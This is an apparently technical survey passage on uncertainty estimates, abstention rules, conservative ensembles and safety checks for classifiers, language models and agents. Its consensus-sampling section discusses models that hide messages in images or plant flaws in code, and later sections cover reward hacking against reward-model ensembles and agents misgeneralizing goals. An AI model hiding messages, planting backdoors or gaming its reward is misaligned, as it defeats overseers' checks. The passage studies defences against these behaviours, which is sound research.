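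The two models then give the same wrong answer on 42 questions. Comparing their answers exposes the first model's other 58 errors, while sampling the first model again would expose none. The comparison also raises 130 false alarms, on questions that only the second model got wrong.

A weaker panel can therefore make a model's errors harder to detect. In the experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues, Llama was the most accurate of the five models on school mathematics. Comparing it with the panel lowered the AUROC for detecting its errors from 0.727 to 0.626, because the other models' mistakes made its correct answers look doubtful. A panel can still help a stronger model, as the same method improved error detection on TriviaQA for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters when the panel consisted of much smaller models.

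For a fixed budget, the evidence favours taking one or two answers from each of several models of similar quality, preferably from different developers, over taking many answers from one model. If only one base model is available, adapters may reveal uncertainty about a new task, but they are a poor check on what the base model has already learned. Neither approach would detect the 42 shared errors in the example. Finding those requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a calculation, a reliable document or a person who knows the answer.

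## Setting the rule for abstaining

An uncertainty estimate changes what the vehicle does only after an engineer chooses a rule for when to answer and when to request help. The right rule depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, how bad a refusal would be, and how much the engineer trusts the probabilities.

### One probability

The oldest rule needs only the probability of the most likely class. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace it to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and refusing to answer costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when

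p > 1 − c

If refusing costs c = 0.2, the classifier answers when p, the probability of its most likely class, is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact value above that level does not matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so a refusal that costs 0.5 or more is never worthwhile. The cost can also vary with the input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For a self-driving car, asking a person might cost more on a motorway than in a car park.

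In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) write the same rule in terms of a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses t / (1 − t), and abstaining scores 0. On average, answering then scores at least as well as abstaining when the chance of being right is at least t. At a threshold of 0.9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

Wu and colleagues asked twelve language models to state their confidence with each answer. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the calibration error was between 49% and 84%, mostly because the models were overconfident. A user who accepted answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 would have accepted many that were much less likely to be right. Image classifiers can have the same problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated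 probabilities contain large errors and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the system abstains because several classes are plausible, from novelty rejection, where it abstains because the input is unlike the training data. Chow's rule is a form of ambiguity rejection, and it rejects a novel input only if the novelty lowers p.

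### The average or the worst case

An ensemble gives several probabilities to choose from, one per member. Suppose hitting an obstacle carries a loss of 10 and asking a person carries a loss of 2, whether or not there is an obstacle. Driving on then has the lower expected loss when the probability of an obstacle is below 0.2. For a new frame, D, the three members give obstacle probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The table compares D with the three earlier inputs.

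| Input | Expected cost of driving on, average | Expected cost of driving on, worst case | Averaging | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | Ask | Ask |
| B | 5.0 | 9.5 | Ask | Ask |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | Drive on | Drive on |
| D | 1.5 | 3.0 | Drive on | Ask |

The two rules differ only on D, where the average probability is 0.15 and the highest is 0.30. On C, the vehicle hits the obstacle under both rules, because no member's probability is high enough to trigger even the more cautious one.

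### Decision rules for credal sets

Judging each option by its worst case is one of several ways to choose with a credal set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares them on six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is known only to be between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
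|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

*Maximin*, the worst-case rule, picks the option with the highest lower expectation, which is bet 5. Its optimistic counterpart, maximax, picks bet 2.

*Interval dominance* discards an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. It discards bet 4, whose expected value is at most 2.30, because bet 5's is at least 2.35. The other five bets remain.

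*Maximality* discards an option if some other option has a higher expected gain under every distribution in the set. Bet 1 beats bet 6 by 0.3 − 0.4p, where p is the probability of heads. This is positive for every p up to 0.70, so maximality discards bet 6. Interval dominance keeps bet 6 because it compares the best case of bet 6 with the worst case of bet 1, which occur at different values of p. Under maximality, bets 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain.

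*E-admissibility* keeps only options that are best under at least one distribution in the set. Bet 2 is best when p is below 0.4, bet 3 when p is between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 above that. Maximin picks bet 5, which is never best. Someone who chose bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 would expect 2.40 whatever the value of p, which is more than the 2.35 from bet 5.

A classifier can treat each class as a bet that pays 1 if the class is correct. In the earlier weather example, the three forecasters' intervals were 0.1 to 0.7 for rain, 0.1 to 0.6 for sun and 0.2 to 0.7 for cloud. Maximin returns cloud because it has the highest lower probability. The ordinary average also returns cloud. The other three rules return all three classes, because each is the most probable class in one of the forecasts and no interval lies entirely above another. With two classes, these three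 rules return a single class only if its lower probability is above one half. An interval of 0.55 to 0.90 for an obstacle gives "obstacle", while the interval of 0.05 to 0.95 on input B gives both classes.

Returning several classes is useful when a person will look at the shortlist, but less useful when a vehicle has to act. On frame D, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all keep both actions, driving on and asking, so the engineer still needs a second rule to choose one.

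Troffaes does not say which rule is best. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility keep fewer options as the credal set shrinks, while maximin usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. When there are many options, interval dominance takes the least computation of the first three. For a thousand options, it requires computing 2,000 expectations, while maximality requires 999,000. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter.

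### Is the average enough?

Defenders of expected utility see no need for any of these rules because, by the Bayesian argument, a single decision depends only on the average probability. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) derives this for any agent that wants the best average outcome. On frame D, the members' expected costs of driving on are 0.5, 1 and 3, which average to 1.5, the same as the cost calculated from the average probability. If each member is equally likely to be right, a vehicle that decides by the worst case incurs, on average, 0.5 more cost than necessary on each such frame.

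The worst-case rule also depends on only one member. If 99 members gave 0.05 and one gave 0.30, the average loss from driving on would be about 0.53, but the rule would still require asking. It is also not the only reasonable form of caution. If the true probability is 0.05, asking loses 1.5 more than driving on, and if it is 0.30, driving on loses 1 more than asking. An engineer who wants to limit the largest avoidable loss would therefore choose driving on, as averaging recommends.

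The main reply is that the weights may be meaningless. Troffaes argues that insisting on a single probability when the evidence does not determine one makes the decision fragile. In his coin example, the best bet changes twice within the permitted range. The vehicle's decision is fragile too. If the random starts had produced three members at 0.30 instead of one, the average of the five would be 0.21 and the vehicle would ask on the same road.

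Philosophers dispute whether decisions made without a single probability can be rational. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010) uses the two bets described earlier to argue that they cannot. Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) answers that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if valid, would also prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

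Bayesians also accept a limit on averaging. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that decisions that depend on several outcomes together need accurate joint predictions. Suppose the vehicle must decide once, for ten stretches of road that all look like frame D, whether to drive or ask. A collision ends the trip with a loss of 10, and asking about the whole trip has a loss of 7. If the probability of a collision on each stretch were known to be 0.15, the chance of a collision on the trip would be 80%, and the vehicle should ask. If instead one of the three members is right about all ten stretches, the chance is 40%, 65% or 97%, depending on which member is right. These average 67%, so the vehicle should drive on. The engineer can still average the members' predictions, but only after computing each member's chance of a collision over the whole trip.

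For a single decision, averaging is hard to improve on if the weights used in the average are trustworthy. The argument for using the worst case is strongest when they aren't and a collision would be much worse than an unnecessary question.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

Few developers can put exact numbers, such as 10 and 2, on their costs. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two alternatives. A developer can fix the answer rate, the share of inputs the system answers, and minimize the error among those answers. Or the developer can set a limit on the error and maximize the answer rate. Both approaches require labelled examples that were not used in training.

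#### Conformal sets as a reason to refuse

Conformal prediction, used earlier to build credal sets, can also produce sets of labels that contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use these label sets to decide when to abstain. With two classes, their system answers only when the set holds exactly one label. They interpret a set with both labels as a sign that the input is ambiguous, and an empty set as a sign that it is novel.

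A 95% guarantee for the sets does not mean a 5% error rate among the answers. Suppose that out of 1,000 frames, 600 get a set with one label and 400 get a set with both. About 50 sets miss the right label. A set with both labels cannot miss, so all 50 errors are among the 600 answers, an error rate of 8.3%. In general,

error among answers = (overall error rate − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

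Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that earlier papers used conflicting formulas for this rate, some of them wrong. Their own result is exact when the system learns the right label after each prediction. A system calibrated once, on a limited set of examples, needs an extra margin.

#### Limiting the error directly

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, control the error among answers without using sets:

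1. Run the model on held-out questions, and record each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer was right.
2. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds in advance.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. Use the highest threshold whose bound is within the target. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

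The simplest bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, for e errors among n accepted answers is

e/n + √(ln(1/γ) / (2n))

where γ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. For 15 errors among 500 answers and γ = 0.05, the observed rate is 3% and the bound is 8.5%. An exact calculation for counts of this kind, the Clopper–Pearson bound, gives about 4.6%, so only the exact bound would permit a target of 5%. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one of them passes by luck. The theorem therefore sets γ to δ/K, where δ is the accepted chance that the whole procedure fails.

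The uncertainty score only has to rank wrong answers above right ones often enough to be useful; it does not have to be calibrated. Dong and Shinnou used semantic entropy as the score, computed from ten sampled answers per question. The table gives results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, using the exact bound and averaged over 100 random divisions of the data.

| Model | Error when answering everything | Target 5%: error / answer rate | Target 10%: error / answer rate |
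|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4% / 66% | 9.2% / 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 4.3% / 57% | 9.2% / 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1% / 39% | 9.0% / 61% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | Usually no threshold | 7.1% / 13% |

A stricter target always lowers the answer rate, and the drop is larger for a weaker model. For Vicuna-13B, the procedure found no threshold for the 5% target in 86 of the 100 divisions. In the other 14, the average error was 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee allows some excess error in those 14, because finding no threshold counts as a success. But Dong and Shinnou also departed from the theorem in their experiments by trying every observed score as a threshold and using the full δ for each. They justified this by arguing that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold.

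The guarantee also depends on how correctness is judged. On TriviaQA, where answers are free text, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6, so the bound applies to that measure and only indirectly to whether answers are true.

#### When the guarantee lapses

Like the guarantee for conformal credal sets, both of these guarantees no longer hold when future inputs come from a different source. Suppose the vehicle's threshold gives an error rate of 3% among accepted familiar frames, and the bound is within the 5% target. On a new route, one accepted frame in ten is like input C, and the vehicle is wrong about all of them. The error rate among accepted frames is now 0.9 × 3% + 10%, or 12.7%. The answer rate may not change, so the developer can discover the problem only by checking the vehicle's answers against new labels.

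### Consensus sampling

Thresholds on a score suit models that choose from a list of answers. A generative model can produce an almost unlimited number of outputs, and some harmful ones look harmless. For example, a model can hide a message in an image so well that nobody can find it by inspecting the image. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, observe that the model hiding the message gives that image a much higher probability than other models do. Their method needs k models, a number s of them that the developer assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds, R:

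1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that every model gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

The developer does not have to know which models are safe, or what an unsafe output looks like.

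#### An example with two models

Suppose two models can each write one of three programs, the third of which contains a planted security flaw. Only model 1 is safe. With k = 2 and s = 1, step 3 takes the probabilities the two models give a program and divides the lower one by their average.

| Program | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lower value | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
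| First | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 91% |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 38% |
| Flawed | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5% |

Using the output of a randomly chosen model would give the flawed program 21% of the time. In one round of consensus sampling, the chance of returning a program is its average probability times its chance of acceptance. This equals the lower of the two models' probabilities for that program, which is 1% for the flawed one. The lower values for all the programs add up to 0.60, so the round ends without an output 40% of the time. With three rounds, the method abstains 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time and returns the flawed program about 1.6% of the time.

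#### The guarantee

For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. In the example, that limit is 3 × 1% = 3%. In one round, the chance of returning y is the average of the s lowest probabilities for y, which cannot exceed the average over any particular s models, including the safest. Summing this over the unsafe outputs and the R rounds gives the limit.

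Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can abstain less without raising the worst-case risk. The limit on risk applies to each prompt separately, so risk can build up over repeated use.

#### Overlap and abstention

If Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities, the method abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

Z is large only when the models give similar probabilities to the same outputs. With s = 1 and two classes, 1 − Z is the width of the interval between the models' lowest and highest probabilities for a class, so a single round would abstain 90% of the time on input B. But with s = 1, one hostile model can make the method abstain by giving almost no probability to any output the others would produce.

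A majority of safe models prevents this if the safe models overlap. For three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. It can take 22 rounds to bring that limit below 10%, and the limit on risk is then 22 times the average risk of the safe models.

Models overlap less on longer texts. Suppose one model uses the first of two synonyms 90% of the time and the other uses the second 90% of the time. Their overlap is 0.2 if the choice comes up once, 0.056 if it comes up three times independently, and 0.017 if it comes up five times, although both models are harmless. Real models tend to repeat a wording they have already used, which slows the decline, but Kalai and colleagues accept that today's language models may overlap very little. They suggest steering the models towards a common way of answering,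 or using the method for short, tightly specified outputs.

A test of the method used 30 image prompts, with k = 3 and s = 2. Two of the sources were the same ordinary image generator, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. The method never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. Because the two safe sources were the same model, they overlapped completely, which separately developed models would not. The formula still predicts that about half of single rounds fail, because the third source gave no probability to ordinary images. With only 30 prompts, the observed 37% is compatible with that prediction.

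*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, a follow-up from December 2025, criticizes the method for abstaining too often, in roughly three quarters of its tests, and for weakening when unsafe models work together. It proposes a version that always returns an answer, even when the safe models have nothing in common. The paper measures safety as the share of all attempts that end with a response from a safe model, so every abstention lowers the score. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that the original method is inconvenient than that it is unsafe.

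Shared errors are a more basic limit. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its own rules. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s of the models, while a single jailbreak often works on many models at once. The vehicle's three members overlap completely on input C, so consensus sampling would accept the first draw whatever the value of s, and that draw would be "clear" 99% of the time.

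## Conservative action by agents and optimizers

A classifier's errors don't affect which inputs it receives. For example, fog reaches the vehicle's camera equally often however badly the networks handle it. But when a system estimates the value of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, its errors affect what it does, because it is more likely to pick an option it has overrated.

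Suppose a route planner compares 100 equally good routes, and the error in each estimated value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one is too high by about 2.5. With 1,000 routes, it is too high by about 3.2. Afrin and Shihab prove that for errors of roughly this kind, the overestimate grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of options.

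Averaging an ensemble's predictions only partly removes the overestimate. With five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls from 2.5 to 2.1, and with an unlimited number of members it would fall only to 1.9. All the members usually overrate the chosen route, and in this model they disagree about it no more than about any other route.

Errors can also compound when an agent acts repeatedly, because each action changes the situations it faces next. If a self-driving vehicle overestimates the value of one turn, it can end up on roads unlike any in its training data, where its estimates are even less accurate.

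### Two penalties

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means choosing by a low estimate of each option's value. For an ensemble whose members give scores r_1 to r_M, two versions are common:

minimum = min(r_1, …, r_M)

penalized mean = mean − λ × spread

The spread can be the standard deviation or the variance of the scores. A larger λ makes the choice more cautious. Suppose five models score three answers, and λ is 1.

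| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Y | 7, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 6.2 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Z | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The plain mean picks X, the penalized mean picks Y and the minimum picks Z. The best choice depends on why one model gave X a score of 1. If X has a real flaw that only this model detected, rejecting X is right. If the low score is random error, using the minimum gives up a much better answer with no benefit.

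The penalized mean can fall even when one model's score rises and none drops, which cannot happen with the minimum. If one model's score for Z rose from 4 to 9, the mean would rise to 5 and the standard deviation to 2, so the penalized score would fall from 4 to 3.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. Developers use it in two ways to improve a language model's answers. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Both methods tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking or overoptimization.

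Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles as a defence in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they could measure the "true" score of every answer. The model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers then flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. On these labels they trained five much smaller reward models, which differed only in the random seed of the final training stage.

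With noisy labels and up to 12,500 answers per prompt to choose from, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over single reward models. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance prevented overoptimization, but using the plain mean did not. In reinforcement learning, these two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

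Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They suspected that ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model would be too similar, so they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times for each task. For each task, the 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers from a set of 16 more than half the time.

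Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a member's scores for the same prompt, which causes a problem when taking the minimum across members. Adding 10 to all of one member's scores for a prompt would not change its predicted preferences, but that member would then almost never have the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the scores for each pair near zero.

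On a summarization task, the summary chosen using a single reward model beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of five members from one pretraining run and 90% with five from separate runs. The ensemble figures use the mean of the members' scores, which was usually the best or close to the best way to combine them. Using the minimum did worse overall. The larger judge was trained on the same preference data as the members, so its errors may have matched theirs. Evaluation with a second judge that wasn't trained on that data showed more reward hacking.

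Even ensemble members from separate pretraining runs shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. Training for general quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy shortened them and removed many of the numbers. The members all gave high scores to outputs with these features, so penalizing disagreement among the members could not have prevented the changes.

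The two studies' results differ partly because the studies used different standards of truth. Coste and colleagues measured success against the model that had produced their labels, and the noise they added was random. Human preference data may also contain patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every ensemble member can learn and optimization can exaggerate.

### Does the rule matter?

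Afrin and Shihab repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer reward models. In one experiment, four of them were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. In another, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model that was usually wrong generated the answers, and an exact check identified the correct ones.

Forty-four of the problems had at least one right answer available. The plain mean selected a right answer for 12 of them, and the best single judge did so for 9. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty, and a rule that weighted the judges by how their errors varied together each selected one for 13. None of the differences from the mean was statistically clear, but with so few right answers the test could have missed a modest difference. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges did beat one by 2.8 percentage points.

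A penalty can make a large difference when errors are independent and some estimates are known to be much noisier than others. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated a choice among three options in which the worst one had the noisiest estimate. A policy that ignored the noise did worse than choosing at random in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% for one that took it into account. Their theory assumes that errors average to zero and are independent across answers, but a shared preference for long answers violates both assumptions.

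### One formula for both penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose replacing the single score with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. They then imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but must pay for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

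min over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is large, changing the distribution is expensive and the result approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst case, which gives the minimum. If p is a bell curve with variance σ², the result is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2β). The same formula therefore covers all three rules that Coste and colleagues tried. Applying it to the three answers above, with equal weight on each model, gives:

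| Answer | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.81 | 2.61 | 1.80 |
| Y | 6.06 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Z | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The choice moves from X to Y to Z as β falls. Unlike the penalized mean, this formula never lowers an answer's value when one of its scores rises, and it keeps the value within the range of the scores. At β = 0.5, the variance penalty would give X a value of −2.84, although no model scored it below 1.

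Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because at low β a single low score dominates the exact formula. But a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. They suggest setting β equal to the weight of the penalty for leaving the original model, though they acknowledge that the two have different roles. The paper is theoretical and does not test this choice.

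Like any score computed from the members' outputs, the formula cannot correct an error that they all share.

### Caution in one stage, hacking in the next

Another form of caution keeps a language model close to its starting point during an initial stage of training on fixed data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made later optimization less safe, although developers might expect it to help because the model starts out producing answers similar to those in the reward model's training data.

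In one experiment, three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model were trained on human preferences with low, medium and high conservatism. Each copy was then optimized against an ensemble of three reward models, and its accuracy on school mathematics was tracked. Hacking damage was measured by adding up the amounts by which the relative gain in reward exceeded the relative gain in accuracy. It was 31.1 with low conservatism, 43.0 with medium and 145.8 with high.

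The result is a reason to check the assumption, but the evidence is limited. The experiment covered three settings of one model family, and the conservatism setting also controlled a penalty in the second stage, so the effect of the first stage is not isolated. The damage measure also leaves out most of training, when accuracy had gained more than the reward.

The measurements also fit poorly with Sahoo and colleagues' explanation that conservative training makes answers less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. The variety of the models' predictions was nearly the same at all three levels of conservatism, and the most conservative model's answers were slightly closer to that data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09.

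### Halting where the models disagree

For agents that move through an environment, an ensemble can predict what each action will lead to. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from a fixed record of past behaviour without trying anything out. A planner that trusts a single learned model of the environment can exploit the model's errors, for example by finding a movement that works only in the model. MOReL guards against this in four steps:

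1. Train four networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. For each state and action, find the largest distance between any two of the predictions.
3. If this distance is above a threshold, treat the state and action as unknown and send the simulated agent to a halt state, where it receives a large negative reward at every later step.
4. Search for the best policy in this altered simulation.

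Suppose rewards count for 10% less with each step into the future. A familiar route that earns 1 per step is then worth 10. A shortcut that seems to earn 2 per step would be worth 20, but after three steps it reaches the halt state, where the reward is −1 per step from then on. The shortcut is therefore worth 5.42 − 7.29 = −1.87, so the planner takes the familiar route.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the altered simulation can exceed its true value only by a limited amount. If the starting conditions are known exactly, the limit is

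2γ R_max α / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), R_max is the largest possible reward, and α bounds the model's error in total variation distance wherever the algorithm treats the model as known. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 198, although no policy can be worth more than 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only for very accurate models.

The proof also requires a guarantee of accuracy in the known region, and agreement among four networks is only a substitute for that guarantee. If all four predict that a patch of ice will behave like dry road, the planner will treat the ice as known.

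In experiments with four simulated robots and five data sets for each, MOReL had the best average result in 12 of the 20 combinations, and the best earlier method led in 5. Planning without the halt state worked about as well as some earlier methods at first, but for three of the robots performance could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. Learning was much steadier with the halt state.

Even with pessimism, agents performed worse when trained on poor data. For a simulated walking robot, the average return was 3,709 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,290 with data from random actions.

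Researchers still use the idea. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when it enters an unreliable region, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a halt state. The reward after halting is zero instead of a large negative number, so the prospect of halting deters the agent only where continuing would be worth more than zero. For example, a robot that loses a point at every step might prefer to halt.

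### Planning for the worst member

An agent can halt harmlessly in a simulation, but a moving vehicle still has to choose an action. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes an ensemble trained on recordings of expert drivers. Each member estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a proposed path in the current scene. The worst-case planner rates each path by the lowest of these estimates and takes the path with the highest rating.

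They also tried averaging the logarithms of the estimates, which is already a cautious rule. Suppose three members assign one path likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and all assign another path 0.3. The ordinary averages are 0.60 and 0.30, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.09 and 0.30, so this rule rejects the first path, as the worst-case rule does.

Filos and colleagues compared the rules on recorded drives in two cities. The table gives the distance in metres between the end of the planned path and where the driver went.

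| Rule | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Most favourable member | 7.92 | 8.39 |
| Average of logarithms | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| Worst case | 7.45 | 8.09 |

The worst-case rule did best, but the optimistic rule, which rates a path by its highest estimate, was also better than a single network. The optimistic rule achieved 39% of the worst-case rule's improvement in Boston and 63% in Singapore, so pessimism was not the only source of the gains.

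In this test, the planned path had no effect on what happened next. To test driving itself, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar simulated scenes, and reported that their planners outperformed all the alternatives they tried. They also developed a version that asks an expert driver for help when disagreement is too high and learns from the response.

### Asking for help too late

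Asking for help works only if the agent asks before making a mistake. CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, shows how this can fail. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. The agents had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

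Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help from a second agent trained with the coin in random places. In one set of tests, the first agent asked whenever its action probabilities showed unusual uncertainty, for instance when the most probable action had a low probability. This improved its results, but it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it met the coin in an unusual place.

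Next they tried an anomaly detector on either the screen image or the agent's internal features. Using the internal features worked better than using the action probabilities, while using the image worked only slightly better. But asking at random moments clearly beat the methods based on action probabilities and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough to be useful.

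To find out what information was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the changed levels to decide when the agent should ask. The helper given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. If so, no score computed from them could detect that the coin had moved.

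Trinh and colleagues did not test an ensemble, but one would probably have had the same problem, because Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several random seeds. Ensemble members that have all learned to move right would be unlikely to disagree when the agent passes a coin.

### Guarantees from a set of world-models

Theoretical work has examined what pessimism could guarantee for an ideal agent that computes exact Bayesian probabilities. The agent has a list of world-models that each predict the results of every action, and it updates their probabilities as it observes what happens. The proofs assume that the true model is on the list.

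If the agent initially gives the true model a probability of w, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that the model's probability never falls below δw, however long the agent runs. For example, if w is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that it stays at or above 0.0005. The credal set of all models at or above this level therefore very probably contains the true one.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter use a credal set in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent adds models to the set, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.9995. It rates each plan by its expected reward under the least favourable of these models. It can also let a mentor, such as a person, choose the next action.

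Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if its designers never thought to forbid it.

The second result also requires the list to include a second model that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event first happens, then predicts the lowest possible reward forever. No observation before the event can favour one model over the other, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include the second model in its set, any plan that causes the event looks as bad as possible. For the same reason, the agent avoids new events that would be harmless or beneficial. This does not restrain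 the mentor, and once the mentor has caused an event, the agent may cause it too.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply similar mathematics to a separate safety check in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before an agent acts, the check calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the limit is too high. To set the limit, it multiplies each model's current probability by the probability of harm that model predicts, picks the model with the largest product, and uses that model's prediction. The paper shows that this cautious choice eventually gives a valid limit when observations are independent and come from one fixed source.

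Without independence, they prove that with a chance of at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ (largest product) / (δw)

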